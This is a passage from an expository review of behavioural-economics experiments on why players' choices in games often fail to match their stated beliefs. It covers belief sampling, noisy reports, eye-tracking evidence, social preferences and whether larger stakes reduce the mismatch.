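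Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves reanalysed these data together with two further variants of the game. On average, participants took longer to decide when the bonus was higher. They took longer in five of the eight versions but less time in two, so the effect of money on thinking time depends heavily on the version of the game.

### When more effort does not help

Extra thought helps people little if they don't know how to approach a problem. In the Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues, the ordinary bonus for a correct answer was $1.30 and the large one was $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. Response times were 39% longer with the large bonus, which implies an elasticity of about 0.07, close to the 0.10 in the games.

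The students worked on several kinds of problem:

- Questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- Updating a probability. About 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive test has a chance of only about 8% of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure.
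- Testing a rule by deciding which of four cards to turn over.

| Problem | Extra time with $130 | Correct with $1.30 | Correct with $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Updating a probability, abstract wording | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Updating a probability, intuitive wording | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule, abstract wording | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule, intuitive wording | 28% | 59% | 62% |

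Only the improvement on questions with a tempting wrong answer is statistically significant. The larger bonus made no clear difference on another task, which tested whether an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates. Across the problems in the table, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of a correct answer.

Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people overcome a hasty first answer but not find the right way to think about a harder problem. Anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings will see that the bat and ball would cost 120 together. Checking an estimate of the cancer risk is much harder without knowing how to combine the three percentages.

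Finding the best response to a stated belief is more like the bat-and-ball question, because a player who knows to weight the payoffs by the probabilities can check a first impression. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves had also told participants to aim for the most expected points. A prediction about an opponent is harder to check, which may be why, in the 3-Step game, higher stakes improved the match between beliefs and choices more than they improved the accuracy of beliefs.

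Very large sums might even make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) ran experiments in the United States and India that paid people according to their performance, with rewards from small to very large relative to their usual pay. Very high rewards lowered performance, with some important exceptions. The tasks included throwing darts, fitting pieces into frames and memorising sequences, which nervousness can easily disrupt.

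In Enke and colleagues' study, students' scores fell on both abstractly worded problems, but neither drop was statistically significant. Incentives could also harm performance in games, since working out expected payoffs in one's head strains memory. But Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves associate such harm with rewards of at least a month's salary, and a $20 prize is far less than a month's salary for adults in the United States.

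## Reasons for mismatch that larger payments may not remove

With $20 at stake, 30–40% of choices in the 2-Step and 3-Step games still did not fit the stated beliefs. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves conclude that higher stakes work mainly by reducing mistakes that cost players money and by making players reason harder. Larger payments should therefore help when a mismatch comes from a careless slip or too little thought, but they may do little if a player's beliefs keep shifting or the player wants something other than the most points.

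With $20 at stake, about 15% of players in the 2-Step game chose a dominated action, compared with about 6% in the 3-Step game. Dominated choices so make up roughly 40–50% of the remaining mismatches in the 2-Step game but only 15–20% in the 3-Step game. Shifting beliefs can't explain these choices, because no belief makes a dominated action the best response, but they might explain many of the other mismatches.

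### A new belief for each question

Wolff and Folli argue that people's beliefs about their opponents often shift even when they learn nothing new. Similarly, someone asked whether their football team will win on Saturday might say 60%, then remember an injured striker and say 33%, and later change their mind again, though they would always put a fair coin's chance of heads at 50%. In Wolff and Folli's *belief-sampling* model, a player has a range of probabilities in mind, some more plausible than others, but can't work out the average. Each time a question comes up, the player draws one belief at random from this range and treats it as the truth. In an experiment, the player draws one belief to make the choice and another to report, so the choice may not match the reported belief.

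Take a task with two options, left and right, in which a player wins by choosing differently from the opponent. Suppose a player starts out treating every probability of left as equally likely, then sees opponents choose left twice and right once. The player's average belief is now 60% on left, so right is the best response. But 31% of the time, a belief drawn from the player's range puts less than 50% on left and points to the wrong option. Writing ε for this error rate, the choice fits the report if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

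(1 − ε)² + ε².

A second player has seen left 29 times and right 19 times. The average belief is the same, but the range is much narrower.

| Observed choices | Average belief in left | Draws that point the wrong way | Expected best-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 left, 1 right | 60% | 31% | 57% |
| 29 left, 19 right | 60% | 8% | 86% |

Both players have the same prize and the same payoff gap under their average belief, so the logit rule predicts that they best-respond equally often, whereas belief sampling predicts very different rates. If someone is certain that the opponent has a 51% chance of choosing left, belief sampling predicts that they always choose the best response, but the logit rule predicts that they choose almost at random unless the prize is very large.

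In half of the mismatches that belief sampling produces, the player chooses the best action given their average belief, then reports a sampled belief that favors the other action. An observer would wrongly count these choices as mistakes.

A larger prize has no effect in this model because the draws don't depend on payoffs. It could help if it led players to think more and this made their beliefs steadier. If the first player drew nine beliefs for each question and averaged them, the error rate would fall from 31% to about 7%, and the best-response rate would rise from 57% to about 87%. Similarly, in Gonçalves's theory, players gather more evidence when more is at stake.

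### More information without a better match

Before Wolff and Folli turned to this model, they expected that people who knew more about their opponents would act on their beliefs more reliably, and they designed their four-box experiment to test this. Its 55 participants did 24 tasks each, with a €7 prize for avoiding the box that an earlier participant had chosen. Before most tasks, they saw how between 9 and 360 earlier participants had chosen, and before four tasks they saw nothing. The number of choices shown followed a random order, except that everyone saw all 360 in the last task.

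The best-response rate was about 68% regardless of the amount of information. Wolff and Folli then developed the belief-sampling model to explain this.

Wolff and Folli's explanation is that information can make people less sure. Someone who expects few people to choose the third box, and then sees a sample in which few chose the second, may be torn between the two. To look for such doubt, they checked whether the box that participants reported as least likely was also the least popular in the sample they had seen. If it was, the sample had probably either supported their view or changed it completely; otherwise, it had probably left them in doubt.

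| Least likely box in the report | Fitted best-response rate, very small sample | Fitted best-response rate, all 360 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the sample | 74% | 81% |
| Different from the sample | 62% | 47% |

The two trends roughly cancel out, which would explain why information had no overall effect. The decline in the second row is statistically clear, but the rise in the first row is not clear when the analysis accounts for differences between individuals.

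However, a similar pattern could arise without any random draws if some participants follow the sample when choosing but report a hunch of their own. Their choice and report would then disagree exactly when the hunch differs from the sample, and more often if they trust large samples more. Uncertainty also can't explain every mismatch in the experiment. In the last task, participants saw every relevant choice, which left them nothing to be uncertain about, but some still failed to best respond to their stated beliefs.

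Wolff and Folli also checked whether uncertainty mattered only because it made mistakes less costly. People who are torn between two boxes give them similar probabilities, so choosing the wrong one costs little. If this explained the mismatches, a bigger prize could remove them by making the same mistakes expensive. Wolff and Folli added the gap in stated probability between the best and second-best boxes to their statistical model. When report and sample disagreed, going from no information to all 360 choices lowered the best-response rate by an estimated 12.6 percentage points without this control and 12.8 points with it.

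They then fitted three models to the odd-numbered tasks and used them to predict choices in the even-numbered ones. The mean squared error was 0.196 for the model with only the cost of mistakes, 0.185 for the model with only their measures of uncertainty, and 0.181 for the model with both. The advantage of uncertainty over costs was not significant when they used the first half of the tasks to predict the second half. Adding response times as another indicator of how close the options seemed did not weaken the effect of uncertainty.

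These controls suggest that uncertainty causes mismatches even when mistakes are equally costly, so some mismatches should remain if larger payments make every mistake more costly. The evidence is indirect because the prize was always €7. The controls also rely on payoff gaps calculated from reports that may be random draws. If the gaps are measured badly, some of the effect of costs may appear as an effect of uncertainty.

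### Asking the same question twice

If people draw a new belief for every question, they should sometimes answer the same question differently. Wolff and Folli tested this with 58 new participants, who each did six of the tasks. Participants stated a belief, waited seven seconds, and then answered the same question again without receiving new information. Both answers could earn them money.

The two reports put the lowest probability on the same box in 199 of 348 cases, or 57%. Three quarters of the participants changed which box they rated least likely at least twice in six tasks. Participants read in the instructions that the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some of them to change theirs. But this wouldn't explain why the changes were related to mismatches. When participants' choices fitted their first report, they were about 20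 percentage points more likely to name the same box as least likely in the second.

This instability limits the best-response rate. Ignoring ties, a choice can be the best response to at most one of two reports that name different boxes. The two reports differed 43% of the time, so at least 21% of all comparisons between a choice and a report had to be mismatches. The best-response rate averaged over both reports could not have exceeded about 79%, however large the prize for the choice. A larger prize for the report might help if it led people to settle on one considered answer.

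In the third experiment, participants stated a belief before and after seeing the sample, and then rated their certainty about the second belief from 0 to 100. When their certainty was one standard deviation above their own average, their best-response rate was about four percentage points higher. This held after controlling for the payoff gap. The association is small, and a simpler comparison of certainty after matches and mismatches found no significant difference. Certainty also wasn't randomly assigned, so people may have been both more certain and more consistent in tasks they found easier.

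### How a noisy report makes a good choice look wrong

In Wolff and Folli's experiment, participants stated a belief twice in quick succession. Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, spread the repetitions across a session so that people would think about each game afresh. They studied 164 students in New York, 110 of whom stated beliefs as well as choosing actions. These 110 played six games five times each, in mixed order and without feedback. Each time, they stated how likely a randomly drawn person from an earlier stage was to choose each action, then chose their own.

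In every game, one player chose Up or Down and the other chose Left or Right. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | First player X, second player 0 | First player 0, second player 20 |
| Down | First player 0, second player 20 | First player 20, second player 0 |

X ranged from 1 to 80. The second player's payoffs never changed, so the best response was Right if the player thought Up more likely than Down, and Left if less likely.

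On average, a student's highest and lowest reports for the same game were 23 percentage points apart. Beliefs showed no overall trend, and removing each student's own trend reduced this gap only slightly.

Suppose a second player's belief never changes and they always choose the best response to it, but they report it with random error. If the errors are normally distributed, a difference of 23 points between the highest and lowest of five reports corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points.

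| Actual belief in Up | Choice | Chance that the report makes the choice look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Right | 31% |
| 60% | Right | 16% |
| 70% | Right | 2% |

This player never makes a mistake when choosing, yet could have a best-response rate of 69%. Small reporting errors can also cause mismatches in the 2-Step game, as the earlier examples showed. A larger prize for the choice can't remove these mismatches, because the choice is already right. They can be removed only if the player reports beliefs more consistently.

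Friedman and Ward show that not all of this variation is reporting error. When a student gave a higher report than they usually did for a game, their choice tended to shift in the direction the report implied. This happened even when the report stayed far enough from 50% that the best response did not change. If the reports had varied only by accident around a fixed belief, the variation would not have predicted choices in this way.

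However, beliefs that change from one round to the next don't cause mismatches if the same belief guides both the choice and the report within a round. In their analysis of reporting errors, Friedman and Ward assume that each student has one belief per round, while Wolff and Folli assume a separate draw of the belief for each question. Second players' reports varied, but they chose the best response to their stated belief 85% of the time, which suggests that the choice and the report in a round often came from the same belief. First players, who had to compare unequal payoffs, chose the best response to their stated belief only 64% of the time.

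Participants in the 2-Step and 3-Step games also answered both questions at once, so their beliefs had little time to change. Belief sampling is therefore probably a weaker explanation in these games than in experiments that separate the two questions.

### What noisy beliefs imply about larger payments

Friedman and Ward compared the importance of noise in beliefs and noise in actions by removing one at a time. To remove noise in beliefs, they replaced a student's five belief reports for a game with their median, and predicted choices from a formula that allows for mistakes. To remove noise in actions, they kept all five reports and assumed the student always best-responded. They then measured how far each prediction was from how often the student chose each action.

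| Prediction | Average error, first players | Average error, second players |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in actions only | 11 points | 13 points |
| Noise in beliefs only | 11 points | 16 points |
| Random choice | 36 points | 41 points |

Noise in beliefs and noise in actions explain the data about equally well. Four second players account for much of the difference in the last column, because they almost always chose the action that was worse given their own stated beliefs. Without these four, noise in beliefs explains the data slightly better.

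Whether noise in actions or noise in beliefs matters more depends partly on the method. In a 2019 draft, Friedman and Ward removed noise in beliefs by replacing players' stated beliefs with their opponents' actual frequencies of play. They concluded that noise in actions mattered more for first players, while noise in beliefs mattered more for second players.

The usual theories of noisy beliefs give the same prediction at any scale of payoffs, so a researcher who ignores noise in beliefs will attribute all the variation in choices to payoff-dependent mistakes and overestimate how much of it a larger prize will remove. In the direct experiment, raising the stakes fortyfold seems to have made choices only about 2.5 times as sensitive to each point. Noisy beliefs could be part of the reason, along with arithmetic errors that grow with the prize.

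The students in New York always played for the same prizes, so their data can't show whether money reduces noise in beliefs. Money might reduce it indirectly, since people with $20 at stake in the 2-Step and 3-Step games thought for longer. Asking the same people for their beliefs several times at each stake could test this. If reports varied less at $20, part of the improvement in the best-response rate would come from steadier beliefs.

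### Thinking about the opponent only when asked

Some mismatches are too regular to come from random draws. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people often choose as if their opponent played at random but report beliefs that the opponent will play more strategically. Polonio and Coricelli (2019), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games*, recorded eye movements to study how this happens. Seventy students played 18 games with three actions per player, including the 14 that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used. Half of the students chose actions in all the games before stating any beliefs, and the other half did the reverse. Choices were best responses to stated beliefs 59% of the time, and the order made no significant difference.

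The researchers grouped the students by how their eyes moved between the numbers in the table.

| Where students looked | Students | Best-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly at the opponent's payoffs, in both tasks | 7 | 79% |
| At both players' payoffs when choosing, mainly at the opponent's when stating beliefs | 17 | 59% |
| At their own payoffs when choosing, mainly at the opponent's when stating beliefs | 24 | 54% |
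| Back and forth between the two players' payoffs within a cell | 22 | 56% |

The 24 students in the third row mostly chose the level-1 action, which is the best response to random play. When asked for their beliefs, they expected their opponents to choose the level-1 action too, but the best response to that is the level-2 action. They looked at the information needed to predict their opponents' choices only when they had to make a prediction.

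The seven most consistent students followed the order recommended in game theory, studying the opponent's payoffs first and turning to their own only at the end to find the best response.

A large prize might give people a reason to look at the opponent's payoffs, but the 17 students in the second row did look, and their rate was still only 59%. The first two rows together average about 65%. If the 24 students who ignored the opponent's payoffs had also reached 65%, the overall rate would have risen by only about four percentage points. Getting everyone to look would therefore probably bring only a modest improvement, unless people also used what they saw the way the seven most consistent students did. Those seven may have been better at such problems to begin with.

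In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2022) tried to make people think about the opponent before choosing. One hundred students in Nottingham played eight games with three actions each. In every game, they first ranked all the pairs of payoffs to themselves and the other player, then predicted how many of ten opponents would take each action. They chose their own action last, with their ranking and predictions still on the screen.

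Even with this help, they chose the best response to their stated beliefs only 54% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the rate is about 31%, near the bottom of the range for earlier studies.

The study can't show whether the preparation raised the best-response rate, because the comparison group of 94 students stated no beliefs. Choices did not differ significantly with and without the preparation. The level-2 action made up 41% of choices with preparation and 38% without, and the level-1 action made up 50% with preparation and 46% without.

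These results suggest that failing to consider the opponent is not the main obstacle. The students had just written down their predictions and could see them as they chose. They still had to combine three predictions with nine payoffs, and more money could encourage them to do this more carefully. On average, a mismatch lowered a student's expected payoff by £2 if the game counted, but the choice in each game had only a one in 24 chance of determining the payment, so the average loss was about eight pence. As in other experiments, more costly mismatches were rarer.

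In the 2-Step and 3-Step games, everyone had to state a belief about the opponent alongside their choice, which reminded them of the opponent at both stake levels. Players who still ignored the opponent with $20 at stake did so despite having both a reminder and a financial incentive to think.

### Caring about what the opponent earns

A best-response rate counts any choice that lowers a player's own expected payoff as a failure, which is wrong for players who also care about the opponent's payoff. For example, a player of the 2-Step game might hold the belief of 30%, 35%, 20% and 15%, and value each point for the opponent half as much as their own.

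| Action | Player's expected points | Opponent's expected points | Value to this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 54 | 28 | 68 |
| a2 | 49 | 44 | 71 |
| a3 | 35 | 61 | 65.5 |
| a4 | 22 | 51 | 47.5 |

This player should choose a2, which earns them 5 fewer points than a1 but gives the opponent 16 more. The choice follows from the player's stated belief and goals, so it is not an error. Someone who valued both players' points equally would even choose a3, although it always earns them less than a2.

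The effect of money depends on whose payoffs rise. Multiplying both players' payoffs by 40 keeps their relative sizes the same, so a2 remains the best choice. If only the player's own payoffs rise, each of the opponent's points is worth far less in comparison, and a1 becomes the best choice. The best-response rate then rises because generosity means giving up more money for the same benefit to the opponent, even though the player is no better at acting on beliefs. People may also care less about fairness when very large sums are at stake, as responders in the ultimatum game seem to.

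Polonio and Coricelli identified 14 students who seemed to have such goals. These students kept comparing the two players' payoffs within each cell of the table. The rule that best described their choices adds the two payoffs and subtracts the difference between them. This equals twice the smaller payoff, so someone who follows the rule wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible. The 14 students chose in line with this rule 65% of the time and tended to expect the same of their opponents. They best-responded to their stated beliefs only 54% of the time when judged by their own earnings alone.

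The rankings that Alempaki and colleagues collected can be used to measure how much such goals matter. On average, students ranked £6 for each player above £8 for themselves and £4 for the other player. The researchers recalculated every best response using each student's own ranking instead of their earnings.

| Students | Best-response rate, own earnings | Best-response rate, own ranking |
|---|---|---|
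| All 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 44 who disliked unequal payoffs | 54% | 61% |
| 55 whose rankings ignored inequality | 55% | 55% |

The improvement came almost entirely from the students who disliked inequality, which suggests that the rankings reflected real preferences. Yet even these students chose against their beliefs and preferences 39% of the time. The rankings may miss some motives, such as wanting to reward an opponent who is likely to be kind, but the concern for others that they do capture accounts for only a small part of the mismatch.

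The direct experiment also suggests that generosity did not cause many of the dominated choices. Because of the way it matched players, those with $20 at stake whose opponents had $0.50 could not affect anyone else's earnings. If generosity had been a common cause, dominated choices should have been rarer in this group than among players whose opponents also had $20. In the 2-Step game, the shares of dominated choices were 15.2% and 15.1%, respectively. Participants may not have noticed that their choices affected nobody else, but those who did had no reason to give up points out of generosity.

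### Avoiding the lowest number

Players can also care only about their own payoffs without aiming to maximise the average. Alempaki and colleagues found that students' odds of choosing the best response were about 60% lower when it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game, after accounting for how much the actions' expected payoffs differed. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the mismatches, since recalculating best responses for moderately or strongly risk-averse students left the average rate at 54%.

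Friedman and Ward found something similar even though they paid in chances of winning a prize. When X is 80, Up is the better action for a first player who thinks Left has more than a 20% chance. But students chose Up more than half the time only when they put that chance above about 35%. Up offers 80 points or nothing, and students seem to have valued 80 points less than four times as much as 20. Each point adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so this is a mistake for anyone who simply wants the prize.

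In the 2-Step game, a player who chooses a1 can earn as little as 10 points, while a2 guarantees at least 30. In the 3-Step game, only a3 guarantees at least 20. A player who looks for the safest action will therefore choose a2 in the first game and a3 in the second, whatever they believe about the opponent. These are also the level-1 actions, so it's impossible to tell from choices alone whether a player is looking for safety or failing to think about the opponent.

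Multiplying the prize by 40 doesn't change which row is safest. A larger prize might lead some players to calculate averages instead of choosing the safest row, but it could also make others more anxious to avoid a bad result. Explaining that only the average number of points matters might reduce the mismatch more, although participants in the direct experiment had already read such advice.

### Misreading the task

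A few people seem to act on their beliefs reliably, but in the wrong direction. In Wolff and Folli's third experiment, players won by avoiding the opponent's box, so the box they thought the opponent was most likely to choose was the worst one for them. 30 of the 110 participants chose that box in at least half of the tasks. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who did this, but the number surprised them. The four second players in New York who almost always chose the worse action may have been similarly confused.

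More money helps people who misunderstand a game only if it makes them reread the rules. If they remain confused, trying harder could make their choices match their beliefs less often, because they would apply the wrong rule more consistently. In the 2-Step and 3-Step games, the quiz should have removed the most basic misunderstandings before participants learned their stakes.
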